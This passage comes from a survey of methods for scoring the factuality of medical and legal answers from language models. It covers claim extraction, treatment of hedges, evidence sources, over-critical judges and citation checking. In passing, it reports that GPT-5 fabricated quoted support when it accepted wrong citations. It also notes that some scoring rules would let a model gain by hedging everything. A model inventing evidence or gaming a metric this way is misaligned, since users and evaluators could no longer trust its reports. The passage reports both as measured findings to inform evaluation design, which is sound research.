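| GPT-4o | The same, with the question and full answer | 0.338 | 0.301 |

When the models were also given the full answer, GPT-5.4 did no better with snippets than with atomic claims, and GPT-4o did worse with snippets. GPT-5.4 could apparently recover the missing conditions and links from the full answer. GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret because it gave nearly the same verdict for everything.

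With a strong judge, snippets may be more useful for saving money than for improving accuracy. Checking the whole benchmark with GPT-5.4 cost about $27 for atomic claims and $18 for snippets when each prompt included the full answer, and about $11 for snippets without it. These figures exclude the cost of making the snippets, which was $23.63 when GPT-5.4 grouped claims into snippets and $0.20 with GPT-OSS-20B.

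Splitting the same answers into atomic claims instead of snippets also raises the factuality score. By the human labels, 93.5% of the atomic claims in answers to consumer questions are true, compared with 87.6% of the snippets. For the exam-style cases, the shares are 90.0% and 85.4%. Scores based on snippets are therefore not comparable with scores based on atomic claims.

### Instructions that remove hedges

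Some pipelines lose hedges because their extraction instructions exclude them. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested models on health, finance and law questions that contained false statements. To score the longer answers, it used GPT-5-mini with instructions to extract short facts and "skip any hedging or speculation".

This instruction has two possible meanings. Given the sentence "Vitamin D may prevent some colds", an extractor could skip the whole sentence, which leaves part of the answer unchecked. It could also skip only the word "may" and return "Vitamin D prevents some colds", which sounds more certain than the original. Szelestey and colleagues acknowledge that taking a fact out of context may slightly change its meaning.

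Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, use a narrower rule. They trained a medical model to support its statements with documents it retrieved, and physicians listed the claims that a good answer should contain. The guide for these physicians excludes phrases such as "The evidence suggests..." because they aren't medical claims in themselves.

The guide's sample claims still keep other hedges and conditions. One is that lithium can cause a certain kidney disorder. Another gives the reduced dose of the blood thinner apixaban for patients who meet two of three criteria, with the caveat that poor kidney function alone isn't enough. Splitting that claim at its conditions would produce dangerous advice. But removing "the evidence suggests" can turn a tentative finding into a firm one if nothing else in the sentence marks the uncertainty.

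The examples in the MedScore prompt are inconsistent about hedges. The one about rare tests drops the "may", but another adds one, turning a statement that anabolic steroids carry significant risks into the claim that they "may also carry significant risks". The extracted claims could make an answer seem more confident or more cautious than it was, depending on which example the model follows.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, check directly for missing qualifiers. They trained a small model to extract claims, using a larger model to grade each claim on five points. One is whether the claim includes every time, condition, attribution or other qualifier it needs to be complete and accurate. The grade for this point is "yes", "no" or "not applicable", based only on the question, the sentence and the text around it.

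Their training reward is the geometric mean of the claims' grades, so one bad claim, such as one that has lost its condition, lowers the reward for the whole list. If four claims pass every check and a fifth is graded 0.2, the geometric mean is about 0.72, compared with an ordinary average of 0.84.

The extraction prompt also tells the model to look for relations such as "because" and "if" before splitting a sentence, and to preserve them in the claims. But it excludes suggestions, hypothetical statements and speculation that the writer doesn't attribute to anyone. Much medical advice, such as "If the pain gets worse, call a doctor", falls into these groups. Magomere and colleagues tested their extractor on biographies and general answers, so their results don't show how it would handle medicine. A medical prompt could easily include the check for qualifiers without these exclusions.

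### How to score a hedged claim

The judge's instructions matter as much as the extractor's. Iqbal and colleagues also built a judge that searches for evidence, and its prompt lists hedging among the minor differences to ignore. This keeps the judge from rejecting a claim over trivial wording, but it can also lead the judge to accept an exaggerated claim.

The table shows what happens when a pipeline keeps or removes the hedge in a claim about a made-up drug, assuming that the judge compares the strength of the claim with that of the evidence.

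| The answer | The source | Verdict with the hedge kept | Verdict with the hedge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce pain | It reduces pain | Supported | Supported |
| The drug may reduce pain | It may reduce pain, but the evidence is weak | Supported | Unsupported |
| The drug reduces pain | It may reduce pain, but the evidence is weak | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The drug may reduce pain | It does not reduce pain | Unsupported | Unsupported |

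When the evidence is weak, removing hedges gives a careful answer and an exaggerated one the same verdict. Suppose two answers each make ten claims, and the evidence is strong for six and weak for four. One answer hedges the four weak claims and the other states everything as fact. If the pipeline keeps the hedges, the careful answer scores 100% and the other scores 60%, but if it removes them, both score 60%.

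If the judge ignores differences in strength, both answers can score 100%, and the scores won't reveal the exaggeration. For medical answers, the better default is therefore to keep the hedge and compare its strength with the source. The judge's prompt should state this rule, because "True or False?" doesn't specify how to treat a claim that is stronger than its evidence.

The judge also needs to distinguish between different meanings of "may". In "This drug may reduce pain", it can mean that the writer is unsure whether the drug works. In "This drug may cause a rash", it can mean that the writer is certain the drug causes a rash in some patients. In "You may take it with food", it gives permission. A source that lists a rash as a known side effect fully supports the claim about the rash, but a source that lists pain relief as an unproven use supports only a tentative claim.

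Keeping hedges in claims creates an incentive to hedge everything. The rule in the table passes "may reduce pain" even when the source states with certainty that the drug works. A model that put "may" before every well-established fact would lose no points, but its answers would be less useful and could make a patient doubt a necessary treatment. A pipeline can discourage this by giving a separate label to claims that are weaker than the evidence. Reporting the share of hedged claims next to the factuality score would also show how often a model hedges.

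Exaggeration can have a separate score too. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate answers from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including medical correctness and overclaiming. A higher overclaiming rating means less exaggeration. UltraMedical-8B scored slightly higher than HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on correctness (4.12 vs. 4.05) but lower on overclaiming (3.35 vs. 3.60). The differences are small and come from one judge, but they show how a model can score higher on correctness while exaggerating more.

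## Sources and judges for medical answers

After extracting medical claims with their conditions and hedges intact, the pipeline must check them against a source. Wikipedia was the obvious choice for English biographies, but medicine has at least five candidates, and "supported" means something different for each.

| Source | What "supported" means | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| A model's memory | The judge thinks the claim is true | Nobody can inspect the evidence |
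| A doctor's answer to the same question | The doctor wrote it or implied it | Correct facts that the doctor left out fail |
| Research literature and textbooks | A retrieved passage backs it | The search misses passages, and studies disagree |
| Clinical guidelines | An expert body recommends it | The advice may apply only to some patients or countries |
| The patient's own record | The notes contain it | The notes can be wrong or incomplete |

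Suppose a model tells someone with a stomach ulcer to take ibuprofen for back pain. Research papers support the claim that ibuprofen relieves back pain. A good guideline also includes a warning about ulcers. The patient's record mentions the ulcer but not the effects of ibuprofen. To catch this mistake, a judge needs one source about the drug and another about the patient.

### The same answers scored against four sources

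Huang and colleagues, who wrote the MedScore prompt, checked their 300 rewritten answers from r/AskDocs in four ways. The table gives the average factual precision for each source and extraction prompt.

| Checked against | Claims from FActScore's prompt | Claims from MedScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's memory | 32% | 70% |
| A medical model's memory | 84% | 95% |
| The doctor's original reply | 81% | 93% |
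| A medical corpus | 45% | 63% |

The answers are the same in all eight cells, but changing the source moves the score by up to 52 points, and changing the extractor moves it by up to 38. A medical factuality score therefore means little unless the researchers name the source and the extractor.

When the two models judge claims from memory, their scores differ by 52 points on the claims from FActScore's prompt and by 25 points on those from MedScore's. The medical model's higher scores don't prove that it is the better judge, because a judge that accepted every claim would give a score of 100%. Determining which model judges better would require doctors' labels for individual claims.

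The scores against the doctor's reply are high partly because a model wrote each answer by rewording that reply. They mostly measure how well rewording and extraction preserved the facts. New questions usually have no doctor's reply to score against. When they do, a model would lose points for correctly mentioning a side effect that the reply leaves out.

Checking claims against the corpus gives the clearest sign of false negatives. With MedScore's prompt, the average score is 93% against the doctor's reply and 63% against the corpus. On average, at least 30% of an answer's claims therefore had support in the reply but not in the retrieved passages. If the doctors were right, most of these are true claims that the pipeline rejected. The corpus may lack the fact, or the retriever may miss it because a patient's everyday wording differs from a textbook's. Some practical advice, such as which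 kind of specialist to ask about an unusual test, may never appear in a research paper.

Claims that have become too general cause false positives. A large corpus is likely to contain passages that support a claim such as "Antibiotics help people recover", even when the original advice was wrong. A larger corpus therefore reduces false negatives but makes these false positives more likely.

### When the evidence supports only part of a claim

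A two-way label also doesn't show how often medical evidence is incomplete. *MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used five labels for claims from Chinese medical answers. The model Yi-Large-Turbo answered 1,321 questions from a health website, and another model split the answers into claims and removed those it classified as not worth checking. A Google search then supplied three documents for each of the remaining 7,409 claims.

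| Label | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 66.4% |
| Partially supported | 20.7% |
| Uncertain (related evidence that doesn't settle the claim) | 10.1% |
| Not applicable (irrelevant evidence) | 1.8% |
| Refuted | 1.0% |

The same answers would score 66% if partial support counted as a failure and 87% if it counted as a pass. The evidence contradicted only about one claim in a hundred, so a low score in this set-up would mostly reflect limited evidence.

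Models often failed to make these distinctions. GPT-4o mini had the highest accuracy of the models that worked from a prompt alone, at 71%, compared with 89% for people on a sample of 2,000 claims. In one error, the model labeled as "supported" a claim that meditation, yoga and deep breathing can all help manage stress, although the evidence covered only meditation. In another, it labeled as "partially supported" a claim giving the normal range for a liver enzyme, although the evidence described the enzyme without giving a range.

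GLM-4-Long drafted the labels, and two students with medical backgrounds corrected them. GLM-4-32B, a model from the same family, had the best F1 score among the prompted models. It may have had an advantage if some patterns from the drafts remained in the corrected labels.

### Judges that reject correct medical text

Some judges reject correct medical statements even when no condition is missing and no claim is vague. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with almost the same name, calls this over-criticism. Its test has 1,058 correct texts and 1,058 texts with one error each, built from a Chinese company's unpublished medical encyclopedia, question pages and forum posts. One incorrect text lists intermittent cardiac arrest as a symptom of varicose veins.

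Three licensed medical professionals labelled the texts. The researchers then removed any text that all seven screening models had classified correctly. The remaining texts are harder than ordinary ones, so the error rates below are probably higher than they would be on typical answers.

Twenty models had to decide whether each text contained an error, without any reference source. Because the two groups are the same size, precision and recall reveal how many correct texts a model rejected:

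share of correct texts rejected = recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1)

For DeepSeek-R1, precision was 0.549 and recall 0.910, so it rejected about 75% of the correct texts. The table applies the formula to DeepSeek-R1 and XiaoYi, a Chinese medical model, in four set-ups. In the debate set-up, copies of the model argue over several rounds. MDAgents adds more copies when a text seems difficult.

| Set-up | DeepSeek-R1: errors caught | DeepSeek-R1: correct texts rejected | XiaoYi: errors caught | XiaoYi: correct texts rejected |
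|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91% | 75% | 76% | 38% |
| With three retrieved texts | 87% | 49% | 78% | 31% |
| With debate | 96% | 84% | 82% | 53% |
| With MDAgents | 98% | 83% | 85% | 56% |

If DeepSeek-R1 judged single claims the way it judged these texts, an answer in which 90% of the claims are true would score about 24%, or about 47% with retrieved texts.

He and colleagues suggest that debate makes matters worse because an agent contributes something visible when it proposes a new error but adds nothing when it agrees that a text is correct. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The pattern itself appeared in all five models they tried with debate and MDAgents.

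Longer reasoning did not reliably help. When the researchers made two models reason for longer, the F1 score for locating errors rose from 0.31 to 0.33 for one and fell from 0.51 to 0.49 for the other. In the five-label test by Chen and colleagues, switching on reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 58% to 42% but raised the accuracy of the related Qwen3-30B-A3B from 55% to 63%.

F1 is a poor way to detect over-criticism. A judge that called every text incorrect would have an F1 of 0.667 on this test. The best model without special prompting scored 0.714, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.666, and the medical professionals used as a human baseline averaged 0.752. The professionals' modest score suggests that some of the texts are debatable. A researcher choosing a medical judge should look at how many correct statements it rejects as well as its F1.

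Retrieval helped most, but the test favored it because the search collection held 6,405 texts from the same company, so a retrieved text could closely match the one the model was checking. Authoritative sources aren't enough if the retrieved passages don't address the claim. DeepSeek-R1's F1 for locating errors was 0.605 without a source, 0.682 with the company's texts, and 0.622 with journals, guidelines and other authoritative literature. With the authoritative literature, it found fewer of the errors than it had without any source.

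### Checking a summary against the patient's record

To check a claim that a particular patient had surgery on Tuesday, a judge needs the hospital's notes, because journals and guidelines can't confirm it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks summaries of hospital stays in five steps.

1. Llama 3.1 70B splits the summary into atomic claims.
2. The same model splits every note in the patient's record into short facts. The system stores each fact with the type of note, the kind of author and the time.
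3. For each claim, a retriever combines embedding search with word matching, and a second model puts the results in order of relevance.
4. Llama reads the claim with up to 50 of the retrieved facts and chooses "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". It also writes a reason.
5. The system reports the share of claims with each label and summarises the reasons.

"Not supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or only partly supports, while "not addressed" covers claims about matters the record doesn't mention. A doctor would correct a contradiction, but an unaddressed claim could be either an invention or new information that belongs in the record.

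One model-written summary described a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts. It contained 30 claims, and VeriFact labelled 27 of them "supported". The table shows one of those 27 and the other three.

| Claim | What the retrieved notes contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Several entries with the same diagnosis | Supported |
| Doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock | They intubated him for a procedure | Not supported |
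| He had a history of cardiomyopathy | Extensive heart problems, but no cardiomyopathy | Not supported |
| He arrived with vomiting | No vomiting | Not addressed |

The judge could catch the error about intubation because the extractor kept the reason in the claim. If the extractor had produced "He was intubated" and "He had septic shock", the judge would probably have passed both. The cardiomyopathy claim arguably has the wrong label, since the retrieved notes don't mention the condition. Chung and colleagues found this pattern more generally, with VeriFact too often choosing "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed".

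The number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting. Results were still improving at 50 facts, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed. Searching the patient's whole record also worked better than searching only the latest stay.

The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 intensive-care patients. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the current release of the test data, contains 13,070 labelled statements. Each patient has one summary written by Llama from the available notes alone and one written by a doctor, who could also draw on conversations and notes from other wards. VeriFact agreed with clinicians less often on the doctors' summaries than on Llama's. A doctor's statement can be true but missing from the available notes, just as a fact about a person can be missing from a short Wikipedia page.

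The record can also support false claims. Doctors sometimes copy old text into new notes, and a mistaken diagnosis may remain in earlier notes after someone has corrected it. VeriFact treats all notes as true. It can't assess whether a recorded treatment was a good one, and it doesn't check for important facts that the summary left out. A patient who is new to the hospital may have so few notes that most of an accurate summary counts as "not addressed".

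### Splitting clinical notes into facts

VeriFact relies on a model to split both the record and the summary into claims, so errors in that step remove or distort evidence. One such error occurred with a summary that listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan can't detect.

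*FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) measured how well four models split 2,168 notes from three hospital systems into facts. Precision is the share of extracted facts that follow from the note. Recall is the share of the note's sentences that follow from the full list of facts. GPT-4o judged whether each fact or sentence followed.

| Model | Facts per sentence, discharge summaries | Facts per sentence, procedure notes | Precision, procedure notes | Recall, procedure notes |
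|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.45 | 98.5% | 78.7% |
| o1-mini | 1.55 | 1.45 | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.98 | 1.12 | 95.9% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.89 | 84.2% | 49.4% |

From discharge summaries, o1-mini extracted 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as Llama. The models' errors were mostly omitted facts rather than invented ones. When a model omits a fact from a patient's record, the judge may later reject a true claim because the evidence for it is missing.

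The recall figures somewhat overstate the problem. Clinical notes contain stray units, numbers and broken lines, and the basic measure counts each as a sentence. When Munnangi and colleagues ignored such fragments and gave more weight to sentences with more facts, GPT-4o's recall on procedure notes rose to 92.4%.

Medical experts also reviewed a sample of 20 notes. They judged all of the facts GPT-4o extracted to be correct, but only 45% of Llama's. Only one of the 20 lists was complete, and for some long notes a model extracted more than 200 facts and still missed content. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but it is still safer to keep the original notes searchable alongside the extracted facts so that the judge can find what the extractor missed.

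Evaluators can check whole sentences instead of atomic facts, but many sentences in clinical notes don't state a claim that can be checked. In the VeriFact data, 19.8% of the sentences from doctors' summaries were fragments, instructions, questions or too vague to check. When Llama rewrote the same summaries as atomic claims, only 0.4% of the claims had these problems.

### Claims that are right for one patient and wrong for another

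An answer can be bad advice even if a record supports one part of it and a medical source supports another. Iqbal and colleagues therefore labelled each MedSNIP snippet twice, once in general and once for the patient in the question. Their annotator guidelines give the example that starting the antipsychotic clozapine requires a two-week trial, which could be true in general but false for a patient with treatment-resistant schizophrenia who needs a longer trial.

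However, most of the 124 snippets (4.9%) whose two labels differ seem to be false in general but true for the patient. Annotators marked 13.6% of snippets false in general but only 10.5% false for the patient, a difference of about 78 snippets. Since only 124 snippets have differing labels, at most about two dozen can be true in general but false for the patient. The more common mismatch can arise with a claim like "Clozapine is the right next drug", which is false for most people with schizophrenia but may be right for someone whose other treatments have failed.

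A judge that isn't given the question may therefore accept advice that would harm this patient or reject advice that suits them. The first error, as in the example of ibuprofen and the ulcer, is more dangerous, even if it is rare in this dataset.

Patient-specific labels are also harder to agree on. When six annotators labelled the same 64 snippets, their agreement beyond chance was 0.66 for the general label and 0.47 for the patient-specific one, where 1 is perfect. The annotators could see physicians' verdicts, but these didn't separate the two kinds of correctness, so a doctor might decide some of the 124 cases differently.

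### Searching for evidence and declining to judge

Even with the patient's question, the judge has to rely on memory for medical facts. Iqbal and colleagues tried to fix this with a version of GPT-5.4 that searches the web and PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The judge writes a query based on the snippet, the question and the evidence so far. Each search returns up to three passages from each source. The judge then answers "true", "false" or "abstain" and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. If it abstains or its confidence is below a threshold, it searches again, up to five times.

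The table compares this judge with GPT-5.4 working from memory on the 431 test snippets. F1 measures how well a judge finds false snippets.

| Judge | Snippets scored | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 100% | 0.491 |
| With search | 97% | 0.497 |
| With search, confidence of at least 0.85 | 83% | 0.504 |
| With search, confidence of at least 0.90 | 61% | 0.552 |

When the judge scored nearly all snippets, search raised F1 by only 0.006, which is less than the 0.013 change that repeating the same check can produce. F1 reached 0.552 only when the judge left the least certain 39% of snippets unscored.

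That increase isn't clear evidence that searching helps, because the remaining snippets may be easier and the comparison doesn't include the memory-only judge's F1 on the same 61%. The researchers also tried using the memory-only verdict whenever the searching judge was unsure, which improved results during development but not on the test set.

Leaving claims out also changes what a factuality score measures. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the judge marks six common facts as supported with high confidence but abstains on four claims about unusual drug interactions. The answer's factual precision is 100% if those four are excluded and 60% if they count as unsupported. A pipeline that abstains should report how many claims it skipped, and a doctor should check those claims before anyone relies on the answer.

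## Legal answers: jurisdiction, authority and citations

Legal advice, like medical advice, can be right for one person and wrong for another. A legal claim also holds only in a particular jurisdiction, the place or court system whose law applies. The authorities that support legal claims differ in rank. A statute or a ruling from the highest court binds lower courts, but a dissenting opinion or a law firm's blog doesn't.

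*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when the US government or one of its agencies is a party. If a model answers "yes" and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A), the rule is real and on the right topic, but the answer is wrong for this person.

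### What an extractor does to a deadline

Suppose a model answers correctly: "In a federal civil case, you have 30 days to appeal, or 60 days if a federal agency is a party (Rule 4(a)(1))." Extraction prompts written for general text can lose parts of this sentence's meaning. The extractor in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), for example, is instructed to keep dates, quantities and negation but omit hedges and citations. Its prompt doesn't mention exceptions or jurisdictions. An ordinary extractor might return three claims.

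| Extracted claim | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| You have 30 days to appeal | The court system and the exception are missing |
| You have 60 days to appeal | The condition is missing |
| A federal agency is a party | A condition has become a statement of fact |

A lenient judge would accept the first two claims because both numbers appear in the rule, giving the sentence a factual precision of 67%, while a strict judge would reject all three. The list also omits the citation, so nobody can check it. A better list would have one claim for each deadline, with its condition and the part of the rule that sets it, and a third claim if the answer applies one of the deadlines to the user.

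Extractors designed for law can also separate a rule from its exception. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer and built a scoring method modelled on their process. It splits answers about contracts into "Legal Data Points", labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists important omissions. In their example, an answer states that a customer has 45 days to pay an invoice unless the order form specifies otherwise. The method separates the exception from the deadline and labels the exception irrelevant, although it could change when the customer has to pay.

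The system in *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) checks directly for lost exceptions. It tags each atomic claim with the articles the claim cites. A rule-based filter flags any claim that doesn't reflect the Vietnamese words for "must", "must not" or "except" in the cited passage. The system doesn't rewrite these claims, because a rewrite without direct support could replace one distortion with another.

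### Three checks on a citation

A pipeline that keeps the citations can ask three questions about each one. The table applies them to the wrong answer about the appeal.

| Check | Result for "yes, 30 days" with Rule 4(a)(1)(A) |
|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | Yes |
| Does it say what the answer claims? | Yes, it gives a 30-day deadline |
| Does it bear on the point at issue? | No, because a federal agency was a party |

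The first check is mostly a database search, but a missing entry doesn't prove that a case is fake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a test built from US legal briefs and model-written case summaries, with errors inserted into half of the brief excerpts. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors. GPT-5 looked for other evidence more often and flagged 25.0%. Gaps in a free case-law database can therefore lead a checker to reject correct citations, just as a short Wikipedia page can lead it to reject true claims.

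For the second check, the judge has to read the source. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack page numbers, so even a perfect judge would miss some of these. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, and only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an inserted error. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached 76.1% on this measure but found only 62.8% of the inserted errors, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.

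### Testing whether a citation is on point

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) assumes that the cited case exists and tests whether the cited text supports the specific statement. This overlaps with the second check and covers part of the third, but it doesn't test whether a court has to follow the cited case.

The data are about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and a smaller set from legal briefs. Verma kept only citations that directly support a legal statement and treated the originals as correct. To create wrong ones, Verma replaced the citation in one of three ways:

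- with an unrelated case
- with another case cited earlier in the same opinion
- with a different page of the same case

The model reads the paragraph with the citation marked, then the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gives no page. The prompt follows a structure that law students learn for analysing cases. The model checks whether the source addresses the same legal issue (issue), finds the relevant rule in it (rule), and checks whether the source supports the statement (analysis). It then answers yes or no with a short reason (conclusion).

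The table shows results for the court opinions. The first three columns of figures give the share of wrong citations that each model caught.

| Model | Unrelated case | Case from the same opinion | Wrong page | Correct citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
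| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Across all 14 set-ups, models caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. These differences would greatly affect a factuality score. If 90% of an answer's citations were correct and the rest gave the wrong page, GPT-4o would accept about 63% of all the citations and Claude Opus 4.6 about 93%. Claude's score is much closer to the true 90%, but it would accept nearly two thirds of the wrong citations.

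Models often accepted a page because it was about the same dispute. In one case, the paragraph quoted a ruling that courts must read statements in context, but the substituted page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a sentence that it attributed to the page. It invented support like this in about two thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. In 92% of the misses where the paragraph included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page. A text search could catch many of these errors before a model checks the citation.

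Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to look for quoted words and check the specific page. With this prompt, models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, but every model also rejected more correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 36.4% of correct citations, up from 11.9%.

Three legal analysts checked a small sample, and their labels matched the expected ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the pages counted as wrong may therefore support the statement, which would make the models look worse than they are.

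### The citation audit in L-MARS

*L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) presents a system that searches the web until it judges that it has enough evidence, then answers a question and cites its sources. To check the citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash splits the whole answer into atomic claims and compares each claim only with the source it cites.

The table gives the labels and results for 100 US bar exam questions. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the answers, using a single search, the full L-MARS loop, or a version that also tries to replace broken links.

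| Label | Meaning | One search | L-MARS | L-MARS with link repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source backs the claim | 10.9% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Partially supported | The source backs part of it | 2.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Unsupported | The source opens but doesn't back the claim | 51.4% | 54.1% | 36.5% |
| Citation unreachable | The link is dead, invented or not among the search results | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
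| No citation | The claim has no source attached | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.6% |
| Verifier error | The judge returned no label | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These labels separate problems that FActScore would combine. The source cited for an unsupported claim opens, but it doesn't support the claim. A claim with no citation may be true, but the reader has nothing to check it against. An unreachable citation may be invented, or it may point to a real page that has since moved.

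Yuan and Wang calculate two scores:

precision = supported claims ÷ claims with a citation
recall = supported claims ÷ all claims

The full L-MARS loop scores 27.3% and 23.7% on these measures, for an F1 of 0.254, compared with 0.131 for answers based on one search. Link repair raised F1 to 0.287, a gain that could be due to chance. It also raised precision to 37.0%, although the number of supported claims fell from 147 to 135. When the system can't find a replacement for a broken link, it deletes the citation, and the claim no longer counts against precision. A report on citations should therefore include the share of claims that have no citation.

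None of these scores measures whether the answer is right. Without searching, GPT-5.4-mini chose the correct option for 74% of the questions, but its F1 was zero because it gave no usable sources. The labels also don't reflect a source's legal authority, so a blog post can support a claim as well as a statute can.

The labels are uncertain. One person, helped by a Claude model that opened the links, relabelled 65 claims without seeing Gemini's labels. Chance-corrected agreement with Gemini on whether the source supported the claim was 0.458, below the threshold of 0.55 that Yuan and Wang set in advance. Links caused much of the disagreement, because 15 of 20 that Gemini had reached no longer worked for the human reviewer. Saving a copy of each page during the audit would avoid this. On the 35 claims that neither side labelled unreachable, agreement was still only 0.518, so the comparison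 between systems is more reliable than any single label.

### Canadian answers scored in two ways

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin et al., 2026) adapted FActScore for Canadian case law. A model wrote 532 realistic questions based on court decisions, half in the style of a legal professional and half in that of a layperson. Law students and a paralegal found relevant cases for each question and chose passages for Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft answers from. They then corrected the drafts.

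Gemini 2.5 Pro also splits and scores the answers. The two worked examples in its splitting prompt are about Charles Babbage and Albert Einstein, not law. In the first, the sentence calls Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic, but the extracted claim keeps only "mathematician and philosopher", omitting the two false details. The prompt sets the same "low" coverage for legal answers, so Gemini may drop errors or conditions before it scores the claims.

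The pipeline then calculates groundedness, the share of claims that the case documents support, and accuracy, the share that the expert answer supports. The answering model receives either the experts' documents or the ones its own search found.

| Answering model | Groundedness, experts' documents | Groundedness, own search | Accuracy, experts' documents | Accuracy, own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
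| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 77% | 58% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80% | 74% | 63% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 75% | 71% | 58% | 42% |

The name "accuracy" is misleading because a correct claim fails if the experts left it out. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 of Qwen's failed claims by hand and judged 80% to be irrelevant or too detailed and 8% to be hallucinations.

Groundedness scores have a similar problem. The judge marked some claims as ungrounded in the answers Gemini wrote using its own search. In a sample of 25 of these claims, 60% were false alarms, mostly introductory remarks or summaries of several cases. If that share held for all such claims, Gemini's groundedness would be about 91% instead of 77%. The sample is small, and because it includes only rejected claims, it can't be used to estimate how many ungrounded claims the judge accepted.

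The real errors in this sample and a similar one from Gemma's answers show why legal claims need their context:

- An answer attributed a British Columbia ruling to the courts of Yukon, where the user lived.
- Another presented a minority opinion from the Supreme Court of Canada as binding law.
- A third applied the test for one kind of legal privilege to a different kind.

The experts reviewed only the retrieved documents, for 30 questions, so the study doesn't compare the claim scores with lawyers' labels. They found relevant cases that the automatic measure had counted as wrong, but the ranking of the search systems hardly changed. Checking the documents took them more than an hour per question, which helps explain why nobody has labelled many legal claims by hand.

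Enguehard and colleagues compared LeMAJ's scores directly with lawyers' ratings, but only for questions about contracts. The relevance scores, which also penalise omissions, correlated with the lawyers' ratings at 0.37 on a company dataset and 0.35 on a public one. The other automatic methods they tested did worse, but these correlations are still too low to trust LeMAJ's score for a single answer.

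### Legal statements without a settled answer

Some legal questions have no agreed answer to check against. *Caveat Lector* (2024) distinguishes questions about objective legal facts from those that require interpreting and reconciling rules, which may have no undisputed answer. Suppose two appeal courts disagree about whether an email counts as written notice. A model could state without qualification that it does and cite the court that agrees. The case exists and supports the claim, so L-MARS could label the claim "supported" even though the other court disagreed.

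Taranukhin and Shwartz propose an "unsettled" label for such claims. A model could still pass by explaining that the courts disagree. It could also argue for one side if it describes the current law accurately, presents its view as an argument and mentions the authority against it. They tried their labels only on 18 short answers they had written themselves, so it isn't yet clear how consistently lawyers or judge models would apply them.

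Verma's test has no such label. The model must answer yes or no, and under the prompt's guidance, ambiguous or indirect support generally counts as no. Lawyers often argue by analogy with earlier cases, so this rule could reject citations that a court would find reasonable.

Predictions such as "you would probably win" are even harder to check because the outcome doesn't exist yet. The L-MARS extractor skips conclusions, so a prediction may never affect the score. Zhao and colleagues instead instruct models to describe what courts have decided in similar cases and to avoid a definite yes or no. This replaces the prediction with statements that the scoring judge can check. However, their judge rejected one answer's remark that courts decide the issue case by case, because the model had drawn that conclusion from several rulings. A fairer check would give the judge all the relevant rulings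 and ask whether they justify the conclusion together.

### Civil law and languages other than English

Little research exists on scoring long legal answers claim by claim outside English-language common law. Common-law courts rely heavily on earlier judgments. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains that in civil-law systems, legal codes are the primary source and precedents aren't binding. Zhao and colleagues left Quebec out of their questions because it follows civil law, and Verma excluded statutes. Their results may therefore provide little evidence about answers that rely on a code.

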